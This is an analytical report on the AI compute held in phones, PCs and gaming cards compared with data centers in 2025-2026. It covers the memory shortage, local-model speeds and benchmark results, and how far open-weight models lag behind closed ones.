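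The average price of a new phone in 2025 was about $455, but expensive phones raise the average. Phones under $200 made up 533 million of the 1.27 billion shipped that year, or 42%, so the median phone probably cost between $200 and $300. Many phones near the bottom of the market use chips like Qualcomm's Snapdragon 685, which reads memory at 17 GB a second. These phones usually have 4 to 8 GB of memory. An iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB and reads it 4.5 times as fast. The median phone in use probably has around 6 GB, though no one appears to have measured this directly.

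In the first quarter of 2026, 60% of the phones shipped in North America cost more than $800, according to IDC (2026). Cheap phones dominate in much of Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. A typical new phone in a rich country can therefore run AI models that would not fit on most new phones in a poor country.

### PCs in use

Based on IDC's figures, PC makers shipped about 296 million machines in 2025. If PCs last five or six years, between 1.4 and 1.7 billion are in use, including those in offices and schools, and their average age is about three years.

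Gartner, another market research firm, expected PCs with an NPU to make up 31% of the market by the end of 2025, according to Deloitte. That would be about 90 million PCs that year. IDC (2025) expected most new PCs to be able to run generative AI by 2026. If 50% to 70% of new PCs in 2026 had an NPU, that would add another 130 to 180 million. Adding perhaps 100 million from earlier years, mainly Macs with Apple's own chips, gives a total of 320 to 370 million, or between a fifth and a quarter of PCs in use.

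Many of those NPUs are slow. Intel's first, from late 2023, had 11 TOPS, while Microsoft requires at least 40 TOPS and 16 GB of memory for Copilot+ PCs. Chip makers now build NPUs into most new laptop processors, so owning one is poor evidence that the buyer wanted it. IDC noted early in 2025 that sales of AI PCs had "faced hurdles since their launch".

### Graphics cards among gamers

The best public data on gaming PCs comes from the monthly user survey on Steam, the largest store for PC games. Participation is voluntary, and Steam's owner, Valve, publishes only percentages, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026).

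The most common amount of graphics memory quadrupled from 2 GB in September 2017, according to GameSpot's *Steam Hardware Survey Breakdown And Analysis (September 2017)* (2017), to 8 GB in November 2026, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). The same sources list the GTX 1060 as the most popular graphics card in 2017, with 7.7% of users, and the RTX 5070 in 2026, with 3.68%. The most common amount of main memory only doubled, from 8 GB in GameSpot's *Here's The Most Popular PC Hardware Among Steam Users (February 2018 Update)* (2018) to 16 GB, although 32 GB is now almost as common.

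The survey is less reliable on how many people have more than 12 GB of graphics memory:

| Graphics memory | November 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 33.4% | 25.3% | 35.0% |
| 12 GB | 19.2% | – | 20.8% |
| 16 GB | 8.1% | 25.9% | 17.1% |
| 24 GB | – | – | 2.3% |

The figures for November 2025 come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070* (2025), and those for July from Tom's Hardware's *16GB GPUs and 8-core CPUs officially become the most popular configs* (2026). Gamers' ownership of 16 GB cards cannot really have tripled and then fallen by a third. HotHardware suspects the July figure included PCs without a separate card, whose graphics processors share the main memory. Judd thinks the large swings in November look like a sampling error or a change in how Steam detects memory. The 8.1% from 2025 fits better with the popularity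 of individual cards, most of which have less than 16 GB.

Steam had 132 million monthly users in 2021. If the number is the same today, between 40 and 55 million of them have at least 12 GB of graphics memory, depending on which figure for 16 GB is right. About 3 million have 24 GB. These numbers leave out people who do not use Steam, but powerful cards are rare next to 5 to 6 billion phones. The most popular card of 2026 has three eighths of the RTX 5090's memory and less than a third of its arithmetic speed.

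### How data centers took the memory supply

Phones, PCs and AI servers need two types of memory chip. DRAM is the fast working memory that holds a model while it runs, and NAND flash is the slower storage for files and apps. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's DRAM.

Data-center AI chips use stacks of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. One Nvidia B300 chip has 288 GB of it, as much memory as 36 phones with 8 GB each, but making that memory takes the factory capacity needed to make memory for about 108 such phones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025. The capacity used for their memory could have supplied about 58 million phones, nearly a fifth of the number shipped that quarter. AI servers also need ordinary DRAM and flash storage.

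The memory shortage began in late 2025. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) cites IDC estimates that supply agreements and firm AI orders accounted for about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity by December 2026. Some data-center companies had secured chips before they had the electricity to run them, according to *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (TechSpot, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, average prices rose by 47% for DRAM and 63% for NAND. In August, phone makers paid over four times as much for memory as a year earlier, according to *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026).

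IDC's forecasts show how badly analysts underestimated the shortage at first:

| Date of forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | Average phone price in 2026 | Phone shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | down 5% at worst | $465 | – |
| February 2026 | down 12.9% | $523 | up 1.9% |
| May 2026 | down 13.9% | $550 | – |
| August 2026 | down 16.7% | $581 | down about 3% |
| December 2026 | down 14% | about $585 | down 12.6% |

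IDC's December forecast for 2026 phone shipments was slightly better than its August forecast. Shipments fell by a record 22% in the third quarter, to 255.3 million, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), but in August IDC had expected a 27% fall over the second half of the year. The forecast for 2027 was much worse than before, with 72 million fewer phones.

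IDC now expects phone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 1.09 billion in 2026 and 953 million in 2027, the first year below a billion since 2012. It expects the average phone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. It forecasts that PC shipments will fall by 13.9% in 2026, to 255 million, and to 227 million in 2027, the lowest since 2005. The past year's record is a reason to treat the 2027 forecasts with caution.

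### Who loses out

Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most, because memory makes up a large part of their cost and their makers have little profit to give up. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Popal and colleagues found that shipments of phones under $100 were almost 60% lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) had called that part of the market "permanently uneconomical", because they did not expect memory to return to its old price.

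Shipments of phones under $200 would fall by 353 million, more than the 314 million fall in the whole market, so shipments of phones above $200 would rise by about 40 million. This is partly because higher prices would push some phones past $200. If all prices rose by the 50% that IDC expects for the average over two years, a phone that cost $140 in 2025 would cost $210 in 2027. Some buyers will pay that, but others will keep an old phone or buy a used one.

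In May, IDC expected phone shipments in 2026 to fall by 23% in the Middle East and Africa and 19% in Central and Eastern Europe, but by only 6.3% in North America. In December, it expected Android shipments to fall by 21.4% in 2026 and 15.8% in 2027, and iPhone shipments to fall by only 2.8% in 2027.

The ability to afford devices also varies within rich countries. In a 2025 survey of American households described in a Deloitte hardware outlook, 62% of low-income households expected trouble affording devices in the year ahead, compared with 34% of high-income ones. The survey took place before most of the price increases.

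### How far the shortage sets devices back

Manufacturers can also save money by putting less memory in each device. In an IDC example reprinted in iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*, a phone that came with 12 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage might now have 8 GB and 128 GB at the same price. IDC expected similar cuts to basic PCs. According to Tech Newsday's *IDC warns global PC shipments could further drop in 2026*, the phone cuts could reverse a decade in which mid-range models steadily caught up with flagships in memory. tbreak reports that Nvidia began selling the 12 GB RTX 3060, a gaming card from 2021, again and that by July it was the most popular card on Steam.

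The average memory of new phones could still rise while this happens, because the phones disappearing from the market are those with the least. But the total amount of memory in new phones will probably fall. The average phone shipped in 2027 would need a third more memory than in 2025 to keep the total the same, and manufacturers are cutting the memory in each phone.

The memory shortage is more likely to slow improvement in the phones people own than to reverse it. Even a new phone with reduced memory usually has more than the five-year-old phone it replaces. But people will replace their phones less often. Replacing all 5.5 billion phones in use would take a little over four years at the 2025 rate of sales, and almost six at the rate forecast for 2027. Over 2026 and 2027, makers will ship about 490 million fewer phones than if sales had stayed at their 2025 level, a difference equal to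 nearly a tenth of all phones in use.

The memory shortage mainly restricts devices' memory capacity, which already limited the size of the models they could run. NPUs are less affected because they take up little memory, and their TOPS ratings will probably keep rising. In poor countries, where many people buy phones under $200, a new phone with enough memory for a useful model may become harder to afford than it was in 2025.

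Memory makers plan to expand their factories in 2028, and IDC expects some relief in the second half of that year. It forecasts that PC shipments will then grow by 4.0% and phone shipments by 3.1%, but both markets would still be more than 20% smaller than in 2025. TechSpot notes that much of the new capacity will go first to AI servers because memory makers earn more from them.

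## 2023 to 2026: what AI models a personal device can run

A good phone can run a language model with a few billion parameters faster than its owner can read, and the best gaming card can run one about ten times larger. In August 2025, the best models that fit on such a card did about as well on tests as the world's best models had 6 to 12 months earlier. This lag is probably longer for personal agents, whose tasks take many steps and involve a lot of text.

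### Why one user leaves most of a chip idle

When a chip serves one person, its maximum speed is its memory bandwidth divided by the number of bytes it reads per token.

A model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 GB if each parameter takes 4 bits, or half a byte. A phone that reads 60 GB a second from memory, like the iPhone 16 Pro, can read the whole model 40 times a second. It has to do this once for each token, so it can generate at most 40 tokens, or about 30 words, a second. Those 40 tokens require about 240 billion operations, which is 0.6% of what a 40-TOPS chip can do in a second.

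Quantization, which stores a model's parameters in fewer bits, makes the model smaller and faster. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that going from 16 bits to 8 lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, as did going from 8 to 4. They recommend choosing a larger model and quantizing it heavily. On a set of graduate-level questions, a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits got 49.0% right and needed slightly less memory than a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, which got 48.5% right.

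Like gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-30B-A3B from the Chinese company Alibaba uses only part of its parameters for each token, about 3 billion out of 30 billion. It needs ten times as much memory as a 3-billion-parameter model but can run about as fast.

The table shows the maximum speed for one user, in tokens per second, with every model at 4 bits. A dash means the model does not fit in memory.

| Device | Bandwidth (GB/s) | 3 billion parameters | 32 billion, all used | 30 billion, 3 billion used |
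|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap phone (Snapdragon 685) | 17 | 11 | – | – |
| iPhone 16 Pro | 60 | 40 | – | – |
| Surface Laptop, 16 GB | 135 | 90 | – | – |
| Framework Desktop, 128 GB | 256 | 170 | 16 | 170 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 1,792 | 1,200 | 110 | 1,200 |
| Nvidia H100, one user | 3,350 | 2,200 | 210 | 2,200 |

Real speeds are lower, but they follow bandwidth closely. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same 4-billion-parameter model on three devices. Apple's M4 Max has 9 times the bandwidth of the iPhone 16 Pro and answered 10.5 times as fast. A workstation graphics card with 16 times the iPhone's bandwidth answered almost 15 times as fast as the iPhone.

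Software can use some of the idle arithmetic capacity. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks all of them with one reading of its parameters. When the guesses are right, each reading produces several tokens. The technique works best on predictable text, and the small model takes up extra memory.

### How data centers share one reading

How many conversations have to share one reading of the model to keep an H100's arithmetic fully busy? Suppose that a model has *P* parameters of *b* bytes each, and that the chip can read *W* bytes and perform *C* operations per second. Reading the model takes *Pb* / *W* seconds, and calculating one token for each of *B* conversations takes 2*PB* / *C* seconds. The two times are equal when

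*B* = *bC* / (2*W*)

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations and reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second. An 8-bit parameter takes one byte, so *B* is about 295. The number of parameters cancels out, so *B* is the same for small and large models. With fewer than 295 conversations, the chip is waiting for memory, so it can add another with almost no slowdown. Beyond that point, each new conversation slows down the others. Models that use only part of their parameters at a time need larger batches, because different conversations use different parts.

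The same formula gives about 170 for the phone in the earlier example. Its ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth is roughly the same as a data-center chip's, but the phone has only one user.

Long conversations make batching less effective. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache, which the chip has to read again to generate each new token. Each conversation has its own cache, so batching does not reduce this reading.

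Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, stores 65,536 numbers per token. At 8 bits each, a conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up 0.54 GB. An H100 has 72 GB left after loading the model, enough for 134 such conversations, so its memory fills up before the batch reaches 295. Reading all 80 GB takes 24 milliseconds, so each user gets at most 42 tokens a second. The chip produces 5,600 tokens a second in total, 14 times as many as it could produce for one user.

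Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured gains of similar size on Nvidia's B200, a newer data-center chip. The chip delivered 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule, depending on the model, when it handled 64 requests at a time instead of one. With an 8-billion-parameter model, its power use rose from 255 to 883 watts, but the energy per answer fell from 6,449 joules to 548. Those figures imply it answered about 40 times as many questions per second.

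### Long contexts, heat and battery

A personal agent may need to keep email threads, contracts and web pages in its context while it works. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough for a phone, stores about 57,000 numbers for each token of context. At 8 bits per number, a 32,000-token context takes up 1.8 GB, which is more than the model takes up at 4 bits. The phone has to read the model and the stored context for every new token, so its maximum speed falls from 40 tokens a second to 18.

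The phone also has to process all that text before it can start to answer, and the speed of this step is limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. For a 3-billion-parameter model, reading 100,000 tokens takes at least 600 trillion operations. At peak speed, a 40-TOPS phone chip needs at least 15 seconds for this and an H100 needs 0.3 seconds.

On a gaming graphics card, a long context leaves less room for the model. Epoch AI estimated that an RTX 5090, with 32 GB of memory, can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits with a context of 8,000 tokens. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens per answer. By Epoch's figures, the cache that stores this context would take up about 16 GB, leaving room for only about 25 billion parameters. That estimate may be too pessimistic for recent models, since Epoch assumes about 13 times as much cache per token as Llama 3.1 8B needs.

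A phone's battery and lack of a fan limit how long it can run an AI model. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, an iPhone 16 Pro running a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits used 9.5 watts and took 37 seconds per question. The phone's battery holds about 14 watt-hours, so a full charge would last about an hour and a half, or 140 questions, if the phone did nothing else. The chip would probably slow down before then to avoid overheating. A full charge is enough for an assistant that answers occasional questions, but an agent that works in the background for hours would need a charger and a slower pace.

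### How often local models succeed

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the largest test of local models. They gave about a million questions to more than 20 models and measured their performance on eight types of chip. Half of the questions were prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. Nearly all the rest were reasoning questions in subjects such as math and physics, and about 40,000 were exam questions. They counted a model as local if it used at most 20 billion parameters per token.

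The reasoning and exam questions had known answers. For the ChatGPT prompts, another AI model compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The local model succeeded if its reply was at least as good.

| Year | Best local model | Chip | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% |
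| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% |

Few people own a device with enough memory for the 2025 model. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough for a phone, had a success rate of about 49% on larger hardware. Its success rate was 38% on the iPhone, where it ran at 4 bits and was tested on fewer questions.

Success also depended heavily on the type of question. The best local model succeeded on 89% of ChatGPT prompts but only 65% of reasoning questions, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 83%. On the ChatGPT prompts, the best closed model (one available only through its developer's service) did no better than the best local one, but this may have been only because the prompts were easy or the AI judge could not tell two good replies apart.

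Local models reach a success rate of 88.7% if the best one answers each question, but the researchers chose the best model after seeing which ones had succeeded. With over 20 models, some successes will be luck. On one of the exams, which has ten options per question, at least one of 20 models guessing at random would be right 88% of the time. Real models do much better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes, so luck explains only part of the 88.7%. But to match that figure, a device would have to store all the models and choose between them without knowing the answer. A single local model's success rate of 71.3% is a better guide to what a user would get.

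### How much energy local models use

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that data-center chips were 1.4 to 7.4 times as efficient as the M4 Max when each ran the same model for one user. The 1.4 figure is for the B200, measured in accuracy per watt. The 7.4 figure is for a specialized SambaNova chip, measured in accuracy per joule, which also improves with speed.

The figures for the M4 Max are doubtful. The reported accuracy and efficiency imply that it drew about 350 watts when running Qwen3 models, but a Mac Studio with this chip uses at most 145 watts in total. If the chip drew 145 watts, it beat the B200 on accuracy per watt and roughly matched it on accuracy per joule with Qwen3-8B. The 1.4-fold advantage mentioned in the previous section may therefore not exist, though SambaNova's chip would still be well ahead.

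The advantage from batching is larger, and it is more certain because it comes from comparing the B200 with itself. A home computer could get some of this benefit if an agent worked on several parts of a task at once.

Phones use surprisingly little energy per answer. The iPhone used about 350 joules to answer a question with a 4-billion-parameter model, and the workstation card used 550. The iPhone produced about 1.1 correct answers per kilojoule, while a B200 serving 64 users produced 1.05 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.3 with gpt-oss-120b. This comparison is rough, because the questions may have differed and the B200 ran larger, more accurate models, but it suggests that speed and accuracy are bigger problems for AI on phones than total energy use.

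Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a service that sends easy questions to small models on local machines and hard ones to Qwen3-235B in a data center. When it sorted 80% of questions correctly, it used 64% less energy than sending everything to the large model. The researchers acknowledge that most of the saving comes from using smaller models. A data center could run the same small models in batches and might save even more.

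### From single questions to agent tasks

Single-question tests leave out most of what makes an agent's work hard. To dispute a bill, an agent has to find the bill, read the contract, write to the company and respond to its reply. An agent that gets each step right 71.3% of the time would complete ten steps without a mistake only 3% of the time. Even at 88.7% per step, it would succeed only 30% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, because real agents can correct some of their mistakes and many steps are easier than an exam question.

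In an appendix, Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested open-weight models on 165 assistant tasks that required tools such as web search, and on 80 command-line tasks. They ran the same models on a Mac with an M4 Max and on a server with eight H100s.

| MiniMax-M2.5 | Mac | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant tasks completed | 14.2% | 16.4% |
| Command-line tasks completed | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| Average time, assistant tasks | 51.6 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
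| Average time, command-line tasks | 22.3 seconds | 2.0 seconds |

The Mac completed almost as many tasks as the server, though both failed most of them. With so few tasks, the difference could be chance. But the Mac took 11 times as long. The times are so short that they may be for single steps rather than whole tasks, in which case a long task on the Mac could take many minutes. The test included no closed models, so it shows what a user loses by moving an open-weight model from a server to a Mac, but not how much better the best cloud agents would have done.

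*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) compared local models with closed ones. The local machine was a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, far more than almost any personal computer has. In 53 tests, models had to turn a text into a diagram of causes and effects, or update an existing diagram.

The best local model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed 77% of these tests, and the cloud models passed between 75% and 89%. Kimi took up about 250 GB even at roughly 3 bits per parameter, and needed an average of two and a half minutes per test.

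The overall scores combine types of task on which results differed widely. Kimi passed 23 of 24 tests that involved drawing a diagram from a text, about as many as the best cloud models. It passed only one of eight tests that involved adding to an existing diagram without changing the rest, while seven of the eight cloud models passed at least five. Another local model, GLM-5, passed six of these eight tests but did worse overall.

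Local models also struggled to find errors in large simulation models, succeeding in 0% to 50% of tests. These tests required prompts of 80,000 to 146,000 tokens, and Leitch attributes the low success rates largely to limited memory. An agent does similar work when it revises a document or works through a long file. However, there were only 53 diagram tests, all in one specialized field, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

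### How far local and open-weight models trail

Epoch AI looked at models that fit on one top gaming card at 4 bits and calculated how many months they trailed the best models of any size. It fitted a trend line to the top scores of each group, then took the average distance in time between the two lines. As of August 2025, the lag was 6.3 months on a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and a little over seven months on two sets of exam questions. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people choose which of two anonymous replies they prefer.

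Phones are further behind. Epoch's data include Hunyuan-4B, a model from the Chinese company Tencent that would take up a little over 2 GB at 4 bits. In August 2025 it scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, about 11 months after OpenAI's o1-mini reached that level. It scored 52% on MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects, about 17 months after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed that score. Small models can learn to reason through problems but have less room to store facts, which may explain the longer lag on MMLU-Pro. The developers may also have tuned the model for the science test. The lag on an actual phone could be longer than 17 months, since quantization and heat reduce performance.

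Open-weight models of any size are closer to the best closed models than they used to be. By SemiAnalysis's measure, open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's model from the early days of ChatGPT, until July 2024. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and DeepSeek V3 nearly matched it that December.

Epoch tracks the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026, Epoch AI put it at four months, or 8 points. More recent estimates vary with the test:

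- In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.
- In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind in a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
- In October, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity skills, as Epoch AI also reports.
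- On December 3, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

These figures apply to people who can rent a server or buy a very large computer. In 2025, requiring the model to fit on a gaming card added roughly three to nine months to the lag. That added delay may have changed since then, because small models have improved while the best gaming cards have not.

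### Why the true lag may be longer

General tests probably make open-weight models look closer to the best closed models than they are in everyday use. Developers can train their models on questions that resemble well-known public tests, and Epoch AI thinks developers of small open models are especially likely to do so. Open-weight models tend to lag further behind on tests with secret questions. The longer lags in furniture assembly, cybersecurity and people's preferences also fit this explanation, although open models may simply be weaker in those areas.

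The way testers run models adds more uncertainty. The newsletter Interconnects found that the lag on Epoch's index has stayed between three and seven months since early 2025, but describes such comparisons as incomplete. Testers usually give every model the same simple tools and a fixed number of tokens, but people use coding models inside programs such as Claude Code, which developers also use in training. If a closed model works especially well with its own company's program, its test score would not reflect that.

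Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may also gain a hard-to-copy advantage by training models directly on feedback from their many users. It predicts that open models will spread mostly in repetitive, automated work, where low cost matters more than top performance.

### A constant lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months measures how long ago the best models were at the same level. Multiplying it by the rate of progress gives the gap in ability, so if progress speeds up and the lag stays the same, the gap grows. According to Epoch AI, the best models gained 14 points a year on its index after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason before answering. A four-month lag equals a gap of 2 points at the slower rate and almost 5 at the faster one.

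In May 2026, Epoch measured an even larger gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress, not four. One likely reason is that new models often score well above the previous record. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, scored 151.6 in April 2026 in Epoch AI's data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Kimi was then about 8 points behind the best model, although a five-month lag would suggest a gap of 6 points.

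yaroslavvb points out the same problem with a different index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 and was 3.4 months behind by date, but the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already had 60.

The same lag can mean a much larger gap in scores where progress is fast. In the furniture test, the top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If it rose steadily, the seven-month lag would have put the best open-weight model 36 percentage points behind, at about 44% when the best closed model scored 80%.

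On tasks of fixed difficulty, weaker models can catch up with the best ones even if they always lag behind them overall. Once a model can reliably sort mail or fill in a form, a better model adds little. Tasks may also require less capability than the lag suggests. GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months, but it was still able to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, at a cost of about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

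## Late 2026: devices, data centers and governments compared

No one publishes a full measurement of who holds the world's AI compute. Epoch AI counts data-center chips but not phones, while IDC counts phones and PCs but doesn't measure how much their chips can compute. Figures that sound complete can mislead. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* reports that companies control 80% of "global compute", but this is their share of the AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues found, which excludes every phone and PC.

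A comparison of all the holders must therefore be an estimate. In the estimate below, consumer devices and data centers had about the same peak arithmetic capacity in late 2026, roughly 41 million and 42 million H100e respectively. Devices had over 90% of the memory, but data centers did nearly all of the AI work.

### Ten times as much computing power in phones?

In *What Does Elon Musk Think About AI on Smartphones?*, Jarich, who heads the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, compared about 5 billion phones at 40 TOPS each with a future in which AI data centers hold 5 million Nvidia H200 chips at 4,000 TOPS each. By this estimate, the phones would have ten times as much computing power as the data centers.

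He presented the comparison as a thought experiment in mid-2025, and three of its inputs need correcting. The H200's rating of 4,000 assumes sparsity, and its dense rating of about 1,980 would give phones a larger share of the total. The number of data-center chips was already out of date, because the quarterly sales in Epoch AI's data add up to between 12 and 13 million H100e by mid-2025. The most important correction is that only about 15% of phones in use have a chip in the 40-TOPS class, and the average is probably below 10 TOPS.

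| Step | Phones (TOPS) | Data centers (TOPS) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.0 × 10^11 | 2.0 × 10^10 | 10 |
| Dense rating for the H200 | 2.0 × 10^11 | 1.0 × 10^10 | 20 |
| Chips sold by mid-2025 | 2.0 × 10^11 | 2.5 × 10^10 | 8 |
| Average phone at 9.5 TOPS | 4.7 × 10^10 | 2.5 × 10^10 | 1.9 |
| Late 2026, with 5.5 billion phones | 5.2 × 10^10 | 8.3 × 10^10 | 0.6 |

Jarich conceded that very few phones had such chips and asked whether phone and data-center chips are comparable. He concluded that phones held more peak computing power than data centers, which was probably true when he wrote it, though phones held less than twice as much.

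### A world total that is too low

The economist DeLong guessed in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs* (May 2026) that the world's computers could together perform 10^10 TOPS. He put only 4 × 10^8 of that in supercomputers, heavily used clouds and company data centers, and most of the rest in devices in pockets and on desks.

The AI chips in data centers, counting the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 at 1,979 TOPS each, total about 4 × 10^10 TOPS. That is four times his figure for the whole world and 100 times his figure for data centers.

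One likely cause is that DeLong mixes units. He cites The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*, which added up the computing power of supercomputers and public clouds in 2023, measured in 64-bit operations. That total included the 550,000 H100s that Nvidia expected to ship that year. On 8-bit numbers, those chips alone perform about 10^9 TOPS, more than twice DeLong's figure for all data centers in 2026. His historical figures are also low. He gives 10^5 TOPS for 2006, but Hilbert and López's count implies about 4 × 10^6 for general-purpose computers.

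He also estimated that 500 people with a Mac Studio like his, which he rates at 100 TOPS, could do 1% of the world's computing if they kept their machines busy. But by his own figures, it would take 50,000 people. If data centers kept all 20 million H100e busy, it would take about 4 million.

His guess about use is more plausible. He thought data centers did about 80% of the real work with 4% of the capacity, which implies that personal devices run at about 1% of their capacity.

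### An estimate for each holder

The figures from here on are this reference's own calculations, based on the device counts given earlier: 5 to 6 billion phones, about half with an NPU, and 1.4 to 1.7 billion PCs, about a fifth to a quarter with one. The number of gaming cards is less certain, because some of Steam's 132 million users have no separate graphics card and many people who own one don't use Steam.

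Each cell gives a low, a central and a high value.

| Devices | In use (billions) | TOPS each | Memory each (GB) | Bandwidth each (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones with a fast NPU | 0.5 / 0.8 / 1.2 | 35 / 38 / 45 | 8 / 9 / 10 | 51 / 60 / 70 |
| Phones with a slower NPU | 2.0 / 1.9 / 1.8 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 5 / 6 / 7 | 25 / 34 / 40 |
| Phones without an NPU | 2.5 / 2.8 / 3.0 | 0.5 / 1 / 2 | 4 / 5 / 6 | 12 / 17 / 20 |
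| PCs with an NPU | 0.32 / 0.35 / 0.37 | 12 / 20 / 35 | 12 / 16 / 20 | 70 / 90 / 120 |
| Other PCs | 1.08 / 1.2 / 1.33 | 1 / 3 / 5 | 8 / 10 / 14 | 25 / 35 / 50 |
| Gaming cards | 0.10 / 0.15 / 0.25 | 80 / 120 / 180 | 8 / 9 / 10 | 280 / 350 / 420 |

Many of the per-device values are judgments based on the specifications of common models. For instance, the 10 TOPS for a slower NPU is close to the rating of the iPhone 12 Pro, and the 120 TOPS for a gaming card is about half that of the RTX 5070, the most popular card on Steam. Phones and PCs without an NPU can still run AI models on their main and graphics processors, so they get a small value instead of zero.

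The central estimate for data centers is 42 million H100e, which is what chipmakers had sold by the end of September 2026 if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year. Chips take about a quarter to install, so roughly that much was running in December. The low estimate of 33 million assumes a two-quarter delay and slightly slower growth, while the high estimate of 50 million assumes almost no delay. For the hyperscalers, the estimate is 70% of each total, close to their share at the end of 2025, and for governments it is the 150,000 to 500,000 H100e given earlier.

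Converting H100e into memory requires an average figure for memory per H100e, because the chips are of different makes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists 13.4 terabytes for a system of 72 GB200 chips and 20.7 terabytes for a system of 72 GB300s. These equal 74 and 114 gigabytes per H100e, compared with 80 for the H100 itself. The estimate uses averages of 80, 90 and 100 gigabytes.

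Epoch AI puts the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second (90% interval of 68 to 75 million), around 300,000 times global internet traffic. That is about 3.5 terabytes per second for each H100e sold by the end of 2025. The newest Nvidia chips have slightly less bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed, about 3.2 terabytes per second per H100e, so the estimate uses 3.3.

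In the results below, the ranges are in brackets and the shares come from the central values. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes.

| Holder | Peak 8-bit operations (million H100e) | Share | Memory (exabytes) | Share | Bandwidth (million TB/s) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 26 (15–44) | 32% | 33 (24–43) | 59% | 160 (106–216) | 38% |
| PCs | 5 (2.5–10) | 6% | 18 (12–26) | 32% | 74 (49–111) | 17% |
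| Gaming cards | 9 (4–23) | 11% | 1.4 (0.8–2.5) | 2% | 53 (28–105) | 12% |
| Hyperscalers | 29 (23–35) | 35% | 2.6 (1.8–3.5) | 5% | 97 (76–116) | 23% |
| Other companies | 12 (10–15) | 15% | 1.1 (0.8–1.5) | 2% | 41 (32–48) | 10% |
| Governments | 0.3 (0.15–0.5) | 0.4% | 0.03 (0.01–0.05) | under 0.1% | 1 (0.5–1.7) | 0.2% |
| **All devices** | 41 (21–77) | 49% | 52 (37–71) | 93% | 286 (183–432) | 67% |
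| **All data centers** | 42 (33–50) | 51% | 3.8 (2.6–5.0) | 7% | 139 (109–165) | 33% |

The device totals may be somewhat low because they leave out tablets, game consoles and cars, as well as the graphics processors in phones and Macs that also have an NPU. But they also include office and school PCs, which individuals use but do not own.

### The ranking changes with the measure

Hyperscalers and phones are nearly tied for first place in peak operations. Their ranges overlap enough that either could be ahead, and devices as a whole could have 30% to 70% of the total. Phones clearly lead in bandwidth, and together they can read slightly more from memory each second than all the AI chips in data centers. Phones and PCs together have over 90% of the memory, and devices as a whole have at least 88% under every combination of low and high values. Governments come last on every measure.

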